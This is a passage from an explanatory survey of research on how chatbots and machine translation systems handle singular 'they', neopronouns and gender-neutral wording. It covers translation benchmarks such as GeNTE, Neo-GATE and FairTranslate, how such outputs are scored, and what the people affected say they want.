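In one original, the writer reassures a colleague that Mrs. Thompson has tomorrow's plans in hand, refers to her as *they* throughout, and quotes Jenny as saying that *they* have everything under control. In GPT-4o's news version, *she* has managed every detail, but Jenny's quotation still has *they*, so the text uses two pronouns for Mrs. Thompson.

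*Mrs.* makes this a hard case, because nearly every reader would expect *she* to follow. The models made most of these changes with titles and family terms, which often indicate a gender. Using *he* for someone's husband when the original has no pronoun is a reasonable inference, but the scoring rules count any added *he* or *she* as gendering. Occupations give clearer evidence, and the models did better with them but still made mistakes. One text used no pronoun for a social worker, and Gemini's humorous version added *her* and *the nice lady*.

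The models sometimes read singular *they* as plural, as the coreference systems of 2022 nearly always did. Gemini changed a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, to *the Jacksons*, and a roofer to *these guys*. When Eli Thompson cooked dinner for *the husband*, GPT-4o wrote *her husband*, apparently treating anyone with a husband as a woman. These errors and several other problems outside the main count, such as *salesperson* becoming *salesman*, together affected only 2.2% of the data.

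Both models are now well behind the strongest ones, and the newest model in any of these four studies dates from May 2025. Current chatbots may do better at keeping *they*, but the studies cannot show it.

### Is it a success to avoid the pronoun?

GPT-4o's sentence about the auditor would pass some of these tests and fail others, because the researchers differed in how they treated text that avoids or neutralises a pronoun.

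| Scoring | No pronoun for the person | *They* for someone the prompt calls *he* or *she* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subramonian and colleagues, automatic | Correct | Misgendering |
| Subramonian and colleagues, by hand | Separate category | Misgendering |
| *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* | Failure | Failure |
| *ProText* | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The case for letting models avoid pronouns is that it does no direct harm. A two-sentence summary that repeats *Riley* gives no false information about Riley, and some people don't want any pronouns used for them. If the source gives no pronoun, using none is also the most faithful choice.

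Avoiding pronouns is less acceptable when a model does it only for some people. If a chatbot writes flowing paragraphs about people who go by *he* and awkward ones about people who go by *xe*, the second group gets worse service, even if the chatbot misgenders no one. Llama 3.1 70B did roughly this. Avoidance can also hide inability, because a single output doesn't show whether the model cannot use *xe* or just produced a sentence without it. Researchers can detect both problems by reporting avoidance separately for each pronoun, as the hand-checked study did.

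Using *they* for everyone is easier to defend when the person is unknown. It is ordinary English for an unidentified salesperson, and it avoids the guesses that models otherwise make from stereotypes. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* leaves *they* out of its stereotype measures, so models get no credit for using it there. To get a full score, a model must use *he*, *she* and each neopronoun equally often for a friend it has no information about, which is a strange target for normal writing.

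When the source gives a person's pronoun, a model that replaces it with *they* discards that information and guesses that *they* is safe. A quarter of Gender Census respondents did not tick *they* among the pronouns they would be happy with, and about three quarters of the trans women in the Common App data chose only *she/her*. If a trans woman's colleagues have avoided calling her *she*, a chatbot that changes *she* to *they* repeats that treatment. *ProText* acknowledges that *they* can misgender someone who has stated a gendered pronoun, but accepts it because none of its texts contains such a statement.

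The researchers' own results give another reason for caution, because the rewrites used *they* unevenly. Gemini changed *he* to *they* for a florist and a hairdresser, jobs that people associate with women, and for a web designer, a job associated with neither gender. The researchers found no case where a model neutralised a pronoun that matched the stereotype. A male firefighter would presumably have kept *he*, so even the use of a neutral pronoun can follow a stereotype.

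## 2019 to 2026: pronouns in translation to and from English

A translation system has to produce pronouns in another language, whereas a chatbot rewriting an English message can keep the original ones. The main risk in translating into English is adding a gender that the source does not give, while the difficulty in translating from English is finding an equivalent for *they* or *xe*.

### Into English: a pronoun for someone of unknown gender

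Korean has words for *he* and *she*, but also everyday expressions that leave gender open. In *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns* (2019), Cho, Kim and colleagues used two of these, the informal pronoun *kyay* and the more formal *ku salam* ("the person"). They wrote 4,236 short sentences describing someone by a job or quality, and translated them with Google Translate and two Korean services, Naver Papago and Kakao.

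Nothing in these sentences shows the person's gender, so the ideal translation is neutral, such as *the person is kind*. The engines hardly ever produced one. Google Translate used a masculine word in about 90% of sentences, a feminine one in 10% and neutral wording in fewer than one in 500. Kakao used a masculine word in 98%. In sentences with *ku salam*, Google Translate used *he* or another masculine word 99.7% of the time, although a word-for-word translation would have been neutral. Papago also used mostly masculine words, but its published figures are inconsistent and imply a feminine share of 5%, 10% or 12%, depending on how the same sentences are divided.

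Cho and colleagues scored each group of sentences with the formula √(*p*w × *p*m + *p*n), where the three terms are the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations. A fully neutral system scores 1, an even mix of *he* and *she* scores 0.5, and a system that always picks the same gender scores 0. Google Translate had the highest average score, 0.30. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that part of its lead came from following stereotypes, because it tended to use *she* for jobs such as hairdresser and fashion designer.

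ChatGPT also had this problem. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, asked the free version to translate sentences about 50 common occupations from Bengali, Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish. They expected *they*, but ChatGPT never used it. In a second set of Bengali sentences, someone gets up, does something and goes to work. The activity sometimes affected the pronoun more than the job did. ChatGPT used *he* for a doctor who brushed their teeth before work, but *she* for one who cooked, cleaned or read a book.

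*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) made the task harder by mentioning a woman and a man in each sentence. One Turkish example says that Sally and Adam are rivals, then that *o* runs faster. The researchers used the test's 3,950 sentences in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. The table compares the three studies. From the third, it includes only the sentences that the researchers wrote to leave the person's gender open and labelled as neutral.

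| Source language and system | *he* | *she* | Neutral, or both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean, Google Translate (2019) | 90% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Korean, Kakao (2019) | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Bengali, ChatGPT (2023) | 58% | 22% | 12% *he/she* |
| Five other languages, ChatGPT (2023) | 76% | 19% | 5% *he/she* |
| Six languages, Google Translate (2025) | 68% | 29% | 0.4% *they*, 0.3% *one* |
| Six languages, GPT-4 (2025) | 50% | 32% | 14% *they*, 2% *one* |

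The missing percentages are mostly translations that varied from day to day, had no pronoun or left out part of the sentence.

GPT-4's 14% is weak evidence of progress because it does not show how often GPT-4 meant *they* as singular. With two people in the sentence, the plural reading is the natural one. Zahraei and Emami read *they* as referring to both people and count it as wrong. Their model answers use *one* instead, as in *The Duke and Duchess are on tour, one likes photography*, though this is hardly idiomatic English. A much smaller model trained on similar sentences scored 87.6% on the test, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. Most of that lead comes from learning to write *one*, since GPT-4 did slightly better on the sentences where the context identifies the person.

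### Into English: when the source gives a gender

*MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google researchers, tests translation systems on 26 languages. It counts an error when a pronoun contradicts a gender given in the source, as when a system translates a Bengali text about an aunt called Sarah as *I really like his jokes*. The test leaves out ambiguous passages and nonbinary people, so it does not measure how often systems use *he*, *she* or *they* when the source gives no gender.

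In December 2023, the seven systems tested were right in 92.7% to 99.1% of the passages they translated into English. GPT-4 did best, but it was right in 66.7% of passages in its worst combination of language, gender and type of passage. All seven did worse when the right answer was *she*. One difficult type of passage was a Spanish sentence that reveals the person's gender only at the end, for instance with *una buena bibliotecaria* ("a good librarian", feminine), although the English translation has to begin with *she*.

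Systems could usually translate gender correctly when the source specified it. In *Translate With Care*, GPT-4 was right in 89.3% of the sentences where the context identified the person, but it wrote *he* or *she* in 82% of those where it did not. The main problem is therefore gendering people whose gender the source leaves open. A system could avoid this by writing *they* or by offering several versions. By 2019, Google Translate had already begun to show both a masculine and a feminine version of some ambiguous sentences.

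*They* is not always the best translation of a genderless pronoun, though. A Turkish novel refers to its hero as *o* throughout, but if the first page establishes that he is a man, an English translation that called him *they* would be odd. These tests mostly use isolated sentences, so they make neutral wording look like a simpler solution than it would be in a long text.

Danish *hen* is a clearer case, because a writer who chooses it over *han* ("he") and *hun* ("she") is deliberately avoiding a gendered pronoun. In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL to translate 48 Danish sentences, each containing one of the three pronouns, into English. The engines turned *hen* into *he* about 72% of the time and never into *they*. The percentage is rough, because only about a third of the sentences can have contained *hen*, but the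 absence of *they* is still striking because it is the obvious English equivalent.

*GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) provides better material for testing neutral output. It contains between 1,250 and 1,850 natural sentences for each of Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, with feminine, masculine and neutral English translations. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues used it to evaluate a GPT-4 program that rewrites a translation in another gender.

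In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, the newest benchmark for such a language, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) tested translations of 1,827 Basque sentences about people's occupations into Spanish and French. All the systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but the Spanish translations used the masculine about 24 times as often as they would if they matched that share. The study shows that newer models still guess people's gender, and choose the masculine more often than the facts justify. It treats gender as either masculine or feminine and does not score neutral translations, so it cannot show whether the models ever avoid guessing.

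### Out of English: marking one person as neutral

In the sentence *The developer argued with the designer because they did not like the design*, *they* refers to the developer. A translator working into Spanish has to choose a gender for both job titles, but the pronoun gives a clue only to the developer's. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) tried to solve this in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* by adding a tag after a job title to mark it as masculine, feminine or neutral.

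Spanish and German have no single accepted neutral form for job titles, so Saunders and colleagues used placeholders. *The trainer*, with a neutral tag, became *DEF entrenadorW_END* in Spanish. A developer could later replace the placeholder article and ending with whichever new forms a community prefers. The researchers further trained existing English–Spanish and English–German systems on a few hundred simple sentences of this kind, then tested the systems on 1,826 sentences containing *they*, *them* or *their*.

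The table shows how often the right person got the neutral form. It also shows the side effect, measured as the percentage-point rise in how often the other person in the sentence got it too.

| Extra training | German, right person | German, other person | Spanish, right person | Spanish, other person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.7% | – | 4.2% | – |
| One person, *their* but no tag | 13.5% | +28.8 | 6.4% | +3.9 |
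| One person, tag and *their* | 27.3% | +28.2 | 25.4% | +25.1 |
| One person, tag only | 23.0% | +39.6 | 32.1% | +27.5 |
| Two people with different tags, full sentences | 20.2% | +18.7 | 38.8% | +10.0 |
| Two people with different tags, job titles only | 19.4% | +4.4 | 56.5% | +0.7 |

Systems trained on sentences about one person tended to apply the neutral form to anyone in a sentence. The German system trained only with tags gave the neutral form to the right person in 23.0% of sentences and must have given it to the wrong person in at least 39.6%. A user who marked the developer as neutral could get a neutral designer and a masculine developer. Saunders and colleagues saw a similar pattern with *he* and *she*. They suggest that the systems learned to change whichever person was mentioned first, which in the test was more often the wrong one.

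Training on two people with different tags almost removed the side effect in Spanish and raised accuracy to 56.5%. In German it reduced the side effect, but accuracy stayed around 20%. Even the Spanish result is well below the 83.1% that the same method achieved for masculine and feminine forms, probably because the system had never seen most of the neutral job titles.

The method also needs a person or a program to place the tag. An automatic tagger agreed with human labels on 84% of the sentences with *he* or *she*, but Saunders and colleagues report no figure for *they*, which coreference systems of that period handled much worse.

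### Neopronouns in three commercial engines

The main experiment in *What about em?* tested what ordinary users would get if they entered English text with neopronouns. Lauscher and colleagues prepared 20 sentence templates, four for each of the five pronoun forms. Half came from an existing set of sentences about occupations, and half were simpler ones about people called Olivia or Liam. The researchers filled the templates with eight pronoun sets:

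- *he* and *she*;
- *they*;
- the neopronouns *xe* and *ey*;
- *vam/vamp/vampself*, a "nounself" pronoun made from a noun;
- an emoji used as a pronoun, and the number *0*, with reflexives such as *0self*.

A few extra sentences for *themself* brought the total to 164 English sentences. Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translated them into Danish, French, German and Italian. Google Translate and Bing also translated them into Farsi, which DeepL did not offer. This produced 2,296 translations.

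Five native speakers of the target languages, including women, men and nonbinary people, judged whether each translation was grammatical and whether it kept the meaning, first leaving the pronoun aside and then including it. They also recorded what happened to the pronoun. A second person checked 50 translations each in German and Italian. Agreement was 0.73 for German and 0.69 for Italian, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the judgements are reasonably reliable but not exact.

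The engines replaced *he*, *she* and *they* with another word about 90% of the time. They copied *xe*, *ey* and *vam* unchanged in roughly 58% of translations and replaced them in about 40%. They copied the emoji pronoun in 68% and the number pronoun in 74%. They rarely dropped the pronoun except in Farsi (14%) and Italian (12%), where speakers often leave out the subject. Google Translate copied the most and DeepL the least.

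When the engines replaced a neopronoun, they often misgendered the person, choosing a gendered pronoun for *xe* or *ey* 56% of the time. For the emoji, 50% of the existing singular pronouns they chose were masculine and 23% were feminine. *They* became a neutral pronoun in 65% of such cases. But the engines replaced only about 40% of the neopronouns, so *xe* and *ey* probably became *he* or *she* in no more than about a quarter of all translations and were more often copied.

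Copying a pronoun into the translation can be a good solution, according to the paper, but the engines often didn't treat the copied word as a pronoun. In German, *Olivia found eir ring* became *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, which means Olivia found a type of ring called an Eir ring. In another sentence, someone tries to steal *eirs*, and the German version has *Eurren*, which is not a word.

The errors extended beyond the pronoun. Averaged over the five languages, the share of grammatical translations was up to 16 percentage points lower than with *he* and *she*, and the share that kept the meaning apart from the pronoun was up to 13 points lower. The emoji scored lowest on both measures. When the pronoun was included, the share that kept the meaning was up to 47 points lower. The researchers told the annotators to ignore how unusual a pronoun was, so unfamiliarity should not explain the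 grammar scores.

Some individual results were much worse. In Farsi, 79% of translations kept the rest of the meaning when the sentence used *he* or *she*, but only 45% did when it used *vam*. In Italian, only half the translations of sentences with *they* were grammatical. Each figure comes from a few dozen translations of the same 20 or so sentences, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. But the results show that an unfamiliar pronoun can make the rest of a translation worse, which affects even readers who have no interest in pronouns.

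Even singular *they* was hard to translate neutrally when the engine had gendered the nouns. In one sentence, an attendant does not want to fight with a guard and gives *them* flowers. The German version makes the attendant a woman (*Wärterin*) and the guard a man (*Wachmann*), so German grammar calls for *ihm* ("him"). The pronoun could have stayed neutral only if the engine had also used neutral wording for *guard*.

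### One sentence with *xe* in German

The sentence *Liam received a good grade, so xe was happy* avoids that difficulty by using a name. In a survey for the same study, German speakers translated a version of it that used *they*. The table adapts their solutions to *xe* and adds two others, copying the pronoun and guessing a gender.

| Approach | German for *so xe was happy* | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
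| Copy the pronoun | *also war xe glücklich* | Many readers will not know the word |
| Use a German neopronoun | *also war dey glücklich* | It may not be the one Liam uses in German |
| Repeat the name | *also war Liam glücklich* | Clumsy in a longer text |
| Leave out the subject | *und war deshalb froh* | Works only if Liam is also the subject of the first half |
| Use a general noun | *deshalb war die Person glücklich* | Impersonal, and the usual pronoun for *Person* is *sie*, which also means "she" |
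| Guess a gender | *also war er glücklich* | Misgenders Liam unless Liam uses *er* in German |

Other forms, such as the possessive in *Liam lost xyr phone*, are harder because a German possessive has to agree with the noun that follows it, as in *sein Handy* ("his phone") but *seine Tasche* ("his bag"). A translator who copies *xyr* has to decide whether to add such endings. Writing *das Handy* ("the phone") avoids that decision.

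### What the people affected wanted

The survey ran in the summer of 2022 and reached people through groups such as Queer in AI and a Swiss transgender network. According to the paper's results section, 44 people took part (its introduction gives 49). Most were between 20 and 30, and German, English and Danish were the most common native languages. Because the group was small and self-selected, the range of answers is more informative than how many people gave each one.

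Respondents could choose more than one way for a system to handle their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular option was to translate to a pronoun in the other language that matched the person's identity. The other options were to copy the pronoun, leave pronouns out, or list several. There was no consensus, and many people also wanted solutions that avoid gender.

Some respondents went by *they* in English but gave only a gendered pronoun, such as *er* ("he"), in their native language. Others used English pronouns even when speaking another language. No fixed rule for translating pronouns can therefore suit both groups. Translating *they* as *er*, for example, would be correct for some respondents but would misgender others.

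Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose how to translate a pronoun. This would work well for someone translating their own biography or an email about a colleague they know, but it would not help someone reading a foreign news article about a stranger, because the reader has no way of knowing which pronoun the stranger uses in the target language. For such cases the researchers recommend wording that avoids gender, which seems the safest default even if it sometimes disappoints people who would prefer a matching pronoun.

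### Retests since 2023

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the neopronoun test on Google Translate, Bing or DeepL, or run a comparable one on the leading language models. The figures for *xe* and *ey* are at least three years old, and it is unclear how well they describe today's systems. Newer translation studies often exclude these pronouns by design. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), for example, tests translation from English into Arabic, Russian and Romanian with only *he* and *she*, and acknowledges that this leaves out singular *they* and neopronouns.

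The closest study to a retest is *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025), which concerns *they*. It had four open models translate sentences about occupations from English into French. The models were Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). In 806 of the sentences, the reference translation uses the newer French pronoun *iel* or another gender-inclusive form. When simply asked to translate, the models produced such a form in 0 to 5 of these sentences. The highest count with any prompt was 86, from Llama 3.3.

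These numbers make the models look somewhat worse than they were. For each occupation, 5 of the 13 sentences (310 of 806 in total) contain no clue to the person's gender in English. A model had no particular reason to choose an inclusive form there, although a masculine one is still a guess. The prompt that produced the 86 also told the models to use inclusive forms only if explicitly asked, and otherwise the usual masculine or feminine, so some of the low scores may result from following that instruction.

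In 246 sentences containing the word *they*, Gemma 2 mostly translated it as a plural, usually *ils*, and still did so in nearly half the sentences with the more helpful prompts. The other models often did worse. Jourdan and colleagues accept that a few of the sentences allow a plural reading, but most do not. The errors therefore often came from misinterpreting singular *they* as plural, and not only from lacking a French word for it.

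ChatGPT had made the same mistake in 2023. When Ghosh and Caliskan asked it to translate *They are a doctor* and 49 similar sentences into Bengali on each of ten days, it used a plural pronoun every time, although *a doctor* is singular. Bengali has several gender-neutral singular pronouns that ChatGPT could have used.

The strongest models may well have stopped making this error, since the best ones in Hartmann's 2026 test could usually distinguish singular *they* from plural. But Hartmann had given them an explanation of the different uses, which someone pasting text into a translation box would not do. Running the 246 French sentences and the 164 English ones from *What about em?* through current systems would be an easy way to check.

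## 2023 to 2026: gender-neutral translation into languages with grammatical gender

When an English text does not specify someone's gender, an Italian translator can choose a gender, use existing neutral wording, or use a new ending such as the schwa (*ə*), called a neomorpheme. Since 2023 researchers have built separate tests for neutral wording and for neomorphemes, and a translation that passes one can fail the other.

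### One English sentence in Italian

The English sentence *I like being surrounded by my friends* doesn't specify anyone's gender. In Italian, the word for *surrounded* normally agrees in gender with the speaker, and the word for *my* agrees with the friends. The versions in the table come from *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024).

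| Approach | Italian |
| --- | --- |
| Masculine default | *Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici* |
| Existing neutral wording | *Mi piace avere persone amiche intorno a me* |
| Neomorpheme (schwa) | *Mi piace essere circondatə daɜ mieɜ amicɜ* |

The masculine version is short and familiar, but it presents the speaker as a man. It also leaves unclear whether the friends are all men or a mixed group.

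The neutral version means "I like having people who are friends around me". *Amiche* is feminine because it agrees with the noun *persone* ("people"), whatever the friends' gender. Every word is ordinary Italian, but the sentence drops *my* and changes *surrounded* to *around me*. A version that keeps *my* ("people I consider my friends") takes 13 words instead of 7.

The schwa version keeps the original structure and meaning, and shows that the writer chose to avoid both genders. However, it changes four of the seven words, and many readers will not know how to pronounce them. Writers who use the schwa system put *ə* in the singular and *ɜ* in the plural, but they have not agreed on all the forms. For the plural *the*, some write *lɜ* and others just *ɜ*.

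### Neutral only when the source gives no gender

*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023) introduced GeNTE, a test of gender-neutral translation from English into Italian. It contains 1,500 English sentences from European Parliament debates, each with a gendered and a neutral Italian translation. Half of the English sentences, including one that begins *I, along with all my colleagues*, do not reveal anyone's gender, so the right translation is neutral. In the other half, a word such as *Mrs* or *him* reveals it and the right translation is gendered, so a system that neutralised everything would get those sentences wrong.

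The researchers chose to put *It is up to an accused employer to prove his innocence* in the neutral half, because *his* refers to any employer. They also edited sentences that mentioned several people so that everyone in a sentence needs the same treatment, which often makes these sentences easier to translate than real text.

They chose parliamentary text partly because of a survey of 98 people, who preferred neutral wording in formal situations. Comparing pairs of translations, respondents preferred the neutral one in 42.5% of answers and the gendered one in 21%, and found them equally good in the rest. Some may have been showing support for inclusive language more than judging the Italian. Respondents preferred slightly longer neutral versions that kept the meaning and tone to short ones that changed either.

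### Why ordinary translation scores fail

Developers usually score a translation by comparing it with a reference translation that a person has written. This works badly for neutral wording because there are so many ways to produce it. Three professional translators neutralised the same 200 GeNTE sentences and all wrote the same thing only about 14% of the time. For *along with all my colleagues*, they wrote:

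- *insieme agli altri membri* ("with the other members");
- *insieme a ogni collega* ("with each colleague");
- *insieme a tutte le persone con cui lavoro* ("with all the people I work with").

If a system produces *insieme a ogni collega* and the neutral reference is the version about people I work with, matching that reference takes six word changes. Matching the gendered *insieme a tutti i miei colleghi* takes only four. A score based on word changes would therefore rate this neutral translation as closer to the gendered reference.

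COMET, a widely used score that compares meanings with a neural network, hardly separates gendered translations from neutral ones because they mean nearly the same thing. The researchers edited DeepL's translations of 100 ambiguous sentences to make them neutral. The edited versions averaged 84.97 against neutral references and 85.26 against gendered ones.

They also used each score to sort individual sentences into gendered and neutral. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, recognised only 52% of the neutral sentences based on DeepL's output, about the same as guessing. A classifier trained on artificial Italian sentences recognised 89% without needing a reference.

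### How often systems produce neutral translations

*A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison in which people checked 200 translations of GeNTE's ambiguous sentences for each set-up. DeepL, Amazon Translate and GPT-4 with an ordinary translation prompt produced wholly or partly neutral Italian only about 3% of the time. Most of these cases were accidental, because a literal Italian translation of a phrase such as *we have addressed* contains no gendered word.

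When the prompt included three examples of neutral translation, GPT-4 wrote fully neutral translations about 65% to 70% of the time and partly neutral ones another 15% of the time. It did almost as well when the test contained none of the words neutralised in the examples, so it was not just copying the examples.

In the best set-ups, the raters found just over 60% of the neutral translations fully acceptable. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a sentence was neutral (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether it was acceptable (0.48, on a similar scale). They disagreed, for example, when GPT-4 translated *journalists* as *persone che lavorano nel giornalismo* ("people working in journalism"). Two raters found the sentence borderline because it repeated *persone*, and the third rejected it, partly because not everyone who works in journalism is a journalist.

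That study left out sentences whose English gives a gender, so it could not show whether GPT-4 would also neutralise those. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) included both kinds in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*. Their test, mGeNTE, adds Spanish, German and Greek to the Italian, with 1,500 sentences for each language. They tested five open models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Phi 4 (14 billion). Each model had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it accordingly.

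The models were good at labelling sentences, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94. They usually translated gendered sentences correctly but were much less reliable on neutral ones. In many model and language pairings, the model gave a neutral translation to fewer than half of the sentences it had just labelled neutral. Qwen did better than this in Spanish and German, and Phi 4 did better in German. Italian and Greek had the lowest rates of correct neutral output.

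Labelling is easier than neutral translation because a model only has to detect whether the sentence contains a word such as *she* or *Mr*. Neutral translation requires new wording, sometimes for several words at once. The researchers also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen's output. The label *neutral* had a similar influence whether the translation was neutral or wrongly gendered, so writing the label first apparently did little to steer the model.

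Guidelines on neutral wording and a description of the model's role both helped, especially with the larger models. Without them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the small models.

All five models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. The 2026 Basque study tested newer models but did not score neutral wording.

### A language model as judge

The Italian classifier cannot score other languages, and nobody could read every output from five models in four languages. The mGeNTE researchers therefore used GPT-4o as a judge, with a method from Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*. One example is a Spanish translation of a sentence about citizens who might feel *swindled or sacrificed*. The judge works in four steps:

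1. It lists the phrases about people: *los ciudadanos*, *se sientan estafados* and *víctimas sacrificadas*.
2. It marks each phrase as masculine, feminine or neutral. The first two are masculine. The third is neutral, because the noun *víctima* is always feminine.
3. It compares each phrase with the English, which gives no gender, and marks the two masculine phrases as wrong.
4. It labels the whole sentence *wrongly gendered*.

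Judges that listed the phrases first were generally more accurate than those that only gave a final label. On Italian translations by people, GPT-4o told gendered from neutral text with an overall accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 81.4% for the classifier. Its best result for German was 95.1%.

Machine translations are a more realistic check because they contain odd wording that a professional would avoid. For mGeNTE, people labelled 1,000 machine translations, and GPT-4o agreed with 92% of the labels (96% in Spanish, 92% in Italian, and 89% in both German and Greek). Qwen 2.5 agreed with 85%. GPT-4o's error rate of about one sentence in twelve is low enough to detect a large difference between models, but too high to rank two that are a few points apart.

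The judge's labels also don't measure translation quality. A translation with one gendered word gets the same label as one with five. *Sono triste* ("I am sad") would count as a neutral translation of *I am happy*, since *triste* has the same masculine and feminine form.

### Neo-GATE: coverage and accuracy

Piergentili and colleagues built Neo-GATE, a test for neomorphemes, from 841 English sentences that do not reveal anyone's gender. For example, the Italian reference translation of *The department chair said they might hire new professors*, using the schwa, is *Lə direttorə del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuovɜ professorɜ*. They stored the gendered words as placeholders, so anyone can fill in a different set of endings.

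A program searches the translation for the masculine, feminine or new form of each word that should change. This sentence has four such words: *the*, *chair*, *new* and *professors*. A model might write *Lə direttorə del dipartimentə ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuovi insegnanti*.

- Coverage is the share of the four words that appear in any of the three forms. The program finds *lə*, *direttorə* and *nuovi*, but not *insegnanti* ("teachers"), so coverage is 3 out of 4, or 75%.
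- Accuracy is the share of the words found that have the new ending, here 2 out of 3, or 67%.
- Coverage-weighted accuracy multiplies the two, which gives 2 out of 4, or 50%.
- Mis-generation counts the other words with a new ending. *Dipartimentə* is wrong because a department is not a person. One such word for every four that should change makes 25%.

No single measure is enough to judge a system. Without examples, the translation model Tower had 77% coverage but 0% accuracy, because it wrote fluent Italian with no neomorphemes (new gender-neutral endings). Mixtral reached 90% accuracy in one set-up, apparently because it used neomorphemes almost everywhere.

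The researchers varied the number of worked examples and asked for the translation alone, after a masculine version, or after both a masculine and a feminine version. The table shows coverage-weighted accuracy with the schwa.

| Model and prompt | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, schwa version alone | 32.5% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4, masculine version first | 30.4% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
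| GPT-4, masculine and feminine first | 17.2% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Mixtral, schwa version alone | 17.9% | 19.5% | 12.3% |
| Mixtral, masculine version first | 14.7% | 35.9% | 36.2% |
| Mixtral, masculine and feminine first | 19.2% | 33.1% | 38.9% |

With instructions but no examples, GPT-4 scored 28.2% and Mixtral 8.4%. Writing the masculine version first probably helped because the model could copy most of the sentence and change only the endings. Neither Tower nor Llama 2 scored above 14% in any set-up.

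For every 100 words that needed a new ending, GPT-4 at its best got 59 right and also put about 47 endings on other words. Typical errors in Mixtral's output were *sperə* for *spero* ("I hope"), which is a verb, and *silenziə* for *silenzio* ("silence"). The measure slightly overstates the number of misplaced endings, because it also counts a correct schwa as an error when it is on a synonym missing from the reference. The four models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may be much better at following such a pattern.

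### French and German

Jourdan and colleagues faced the same lack of a standard when they wrote the French references for FairTranslate. French writers use several inclusive forms of *teacher*, including *enseignant.e*, *enseignant/e* and *enseignantE*, and several pronouns, such as *iel*, *al* and *ul*. The researchers chose one form for each word and published a list of alternatives for others to use. In one reference, a dietitian whose pronoun is *they* becomes *ce.tte diététicien.ne*, but the dietitian's *patients* stay in the ordinary masculine plural.

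Singular *they* is also hard to translate into French because French distinguishes singular *iel* from plural *iels*. The models in FairTranslate often read *they* as plural, so they got the number wrong regardless of how they handled gender. General requests for fairness did not solve the problem. When the prompt described the model as free of gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly, Llama 3.3 used inclusive forms in 19 of 806 sentences, up from none. The extra prompts also made both Llama 3.3 and Mistral use fewer feminine job titles.

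In German, the usual word for *students* is the masculine *Studenten*. A neutral alternative is *Studierende* ("people who are studying"), and *Student:innen* uses a colon to include everyone. *Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024) tested two commercial systems and six other translation models on passages from an encyclopedia and parliamentary speeches. Most produced mainly masculine forms and rarely neutral ones. The mGeNTE results suggest that a detailed prompt can make German translations more neutral, but people using ordinary translation websites don't write prompts.

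### The cost in human editing time

If a system does not produce gender-neutral wording, a person has to add it. The GeNTE project gives a rough idea of the cost. Its three translators each spent 14 hours, at 60 euros an hour, making existing Italian translations gender-neutral. If they divided the unshared sentences equally, each handled about 630, or about 80 seconds and 1.30 euros per sentence. This excludes the time of the linguist who trained them and checked their work.

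*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* mentions only one earlier empirical study of feasibility, in which Lardelli and Gromann (2023) looked at the mental effort of correcting machine translations to be gender-fair. A larger study, *What the Harm?* (2024), found that people took significantly longer to correct translations to the feminine than to the masculine, but it did not measure neutral wording.

In the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), Michal Měchura describes Fairslator, a tool that finds ambiguous words in the source, asks the user which meaning is intended and rewrites the translation. A planned new version will let editors accept a rewrite with one click. Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have also introduced features for rewriting translations in another gender or form of address. Sofie Decock reported at the 2026 workshop that interpreters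 became more fluent and accurate after lessons in nonbinary language.

### Rewording or new endings

The best argument for neutral rewording is that readers don't have to learn a new ending or wonder what it signals. Anyone can read *le persone in pensione* ("people in retirement") aloud. Rewording also adds nothing to the meaning of the source. An English speaker who says *pensioners* is not usually making a point about gender, and a translation with a schwa could make it look as if they were.

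The best argument for neomorphemes is that, as Piergentili and colleagues point out, some people choose these forms for themselves as an open statement of identity, which rewording would hide. Rewording can also be too stiff for a text message, even if it suits a parliament. New endings keep sentences short and work for words with no good neutral equivalent, such as many family terms.

These arguments mostly apply to different situations. Rewording is safer for strangers and mixed groups. Removing the schwa for someone who uses it has the same drawback as replacing a stated *xe* with the person's name.

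### Critics, supporters and official rules

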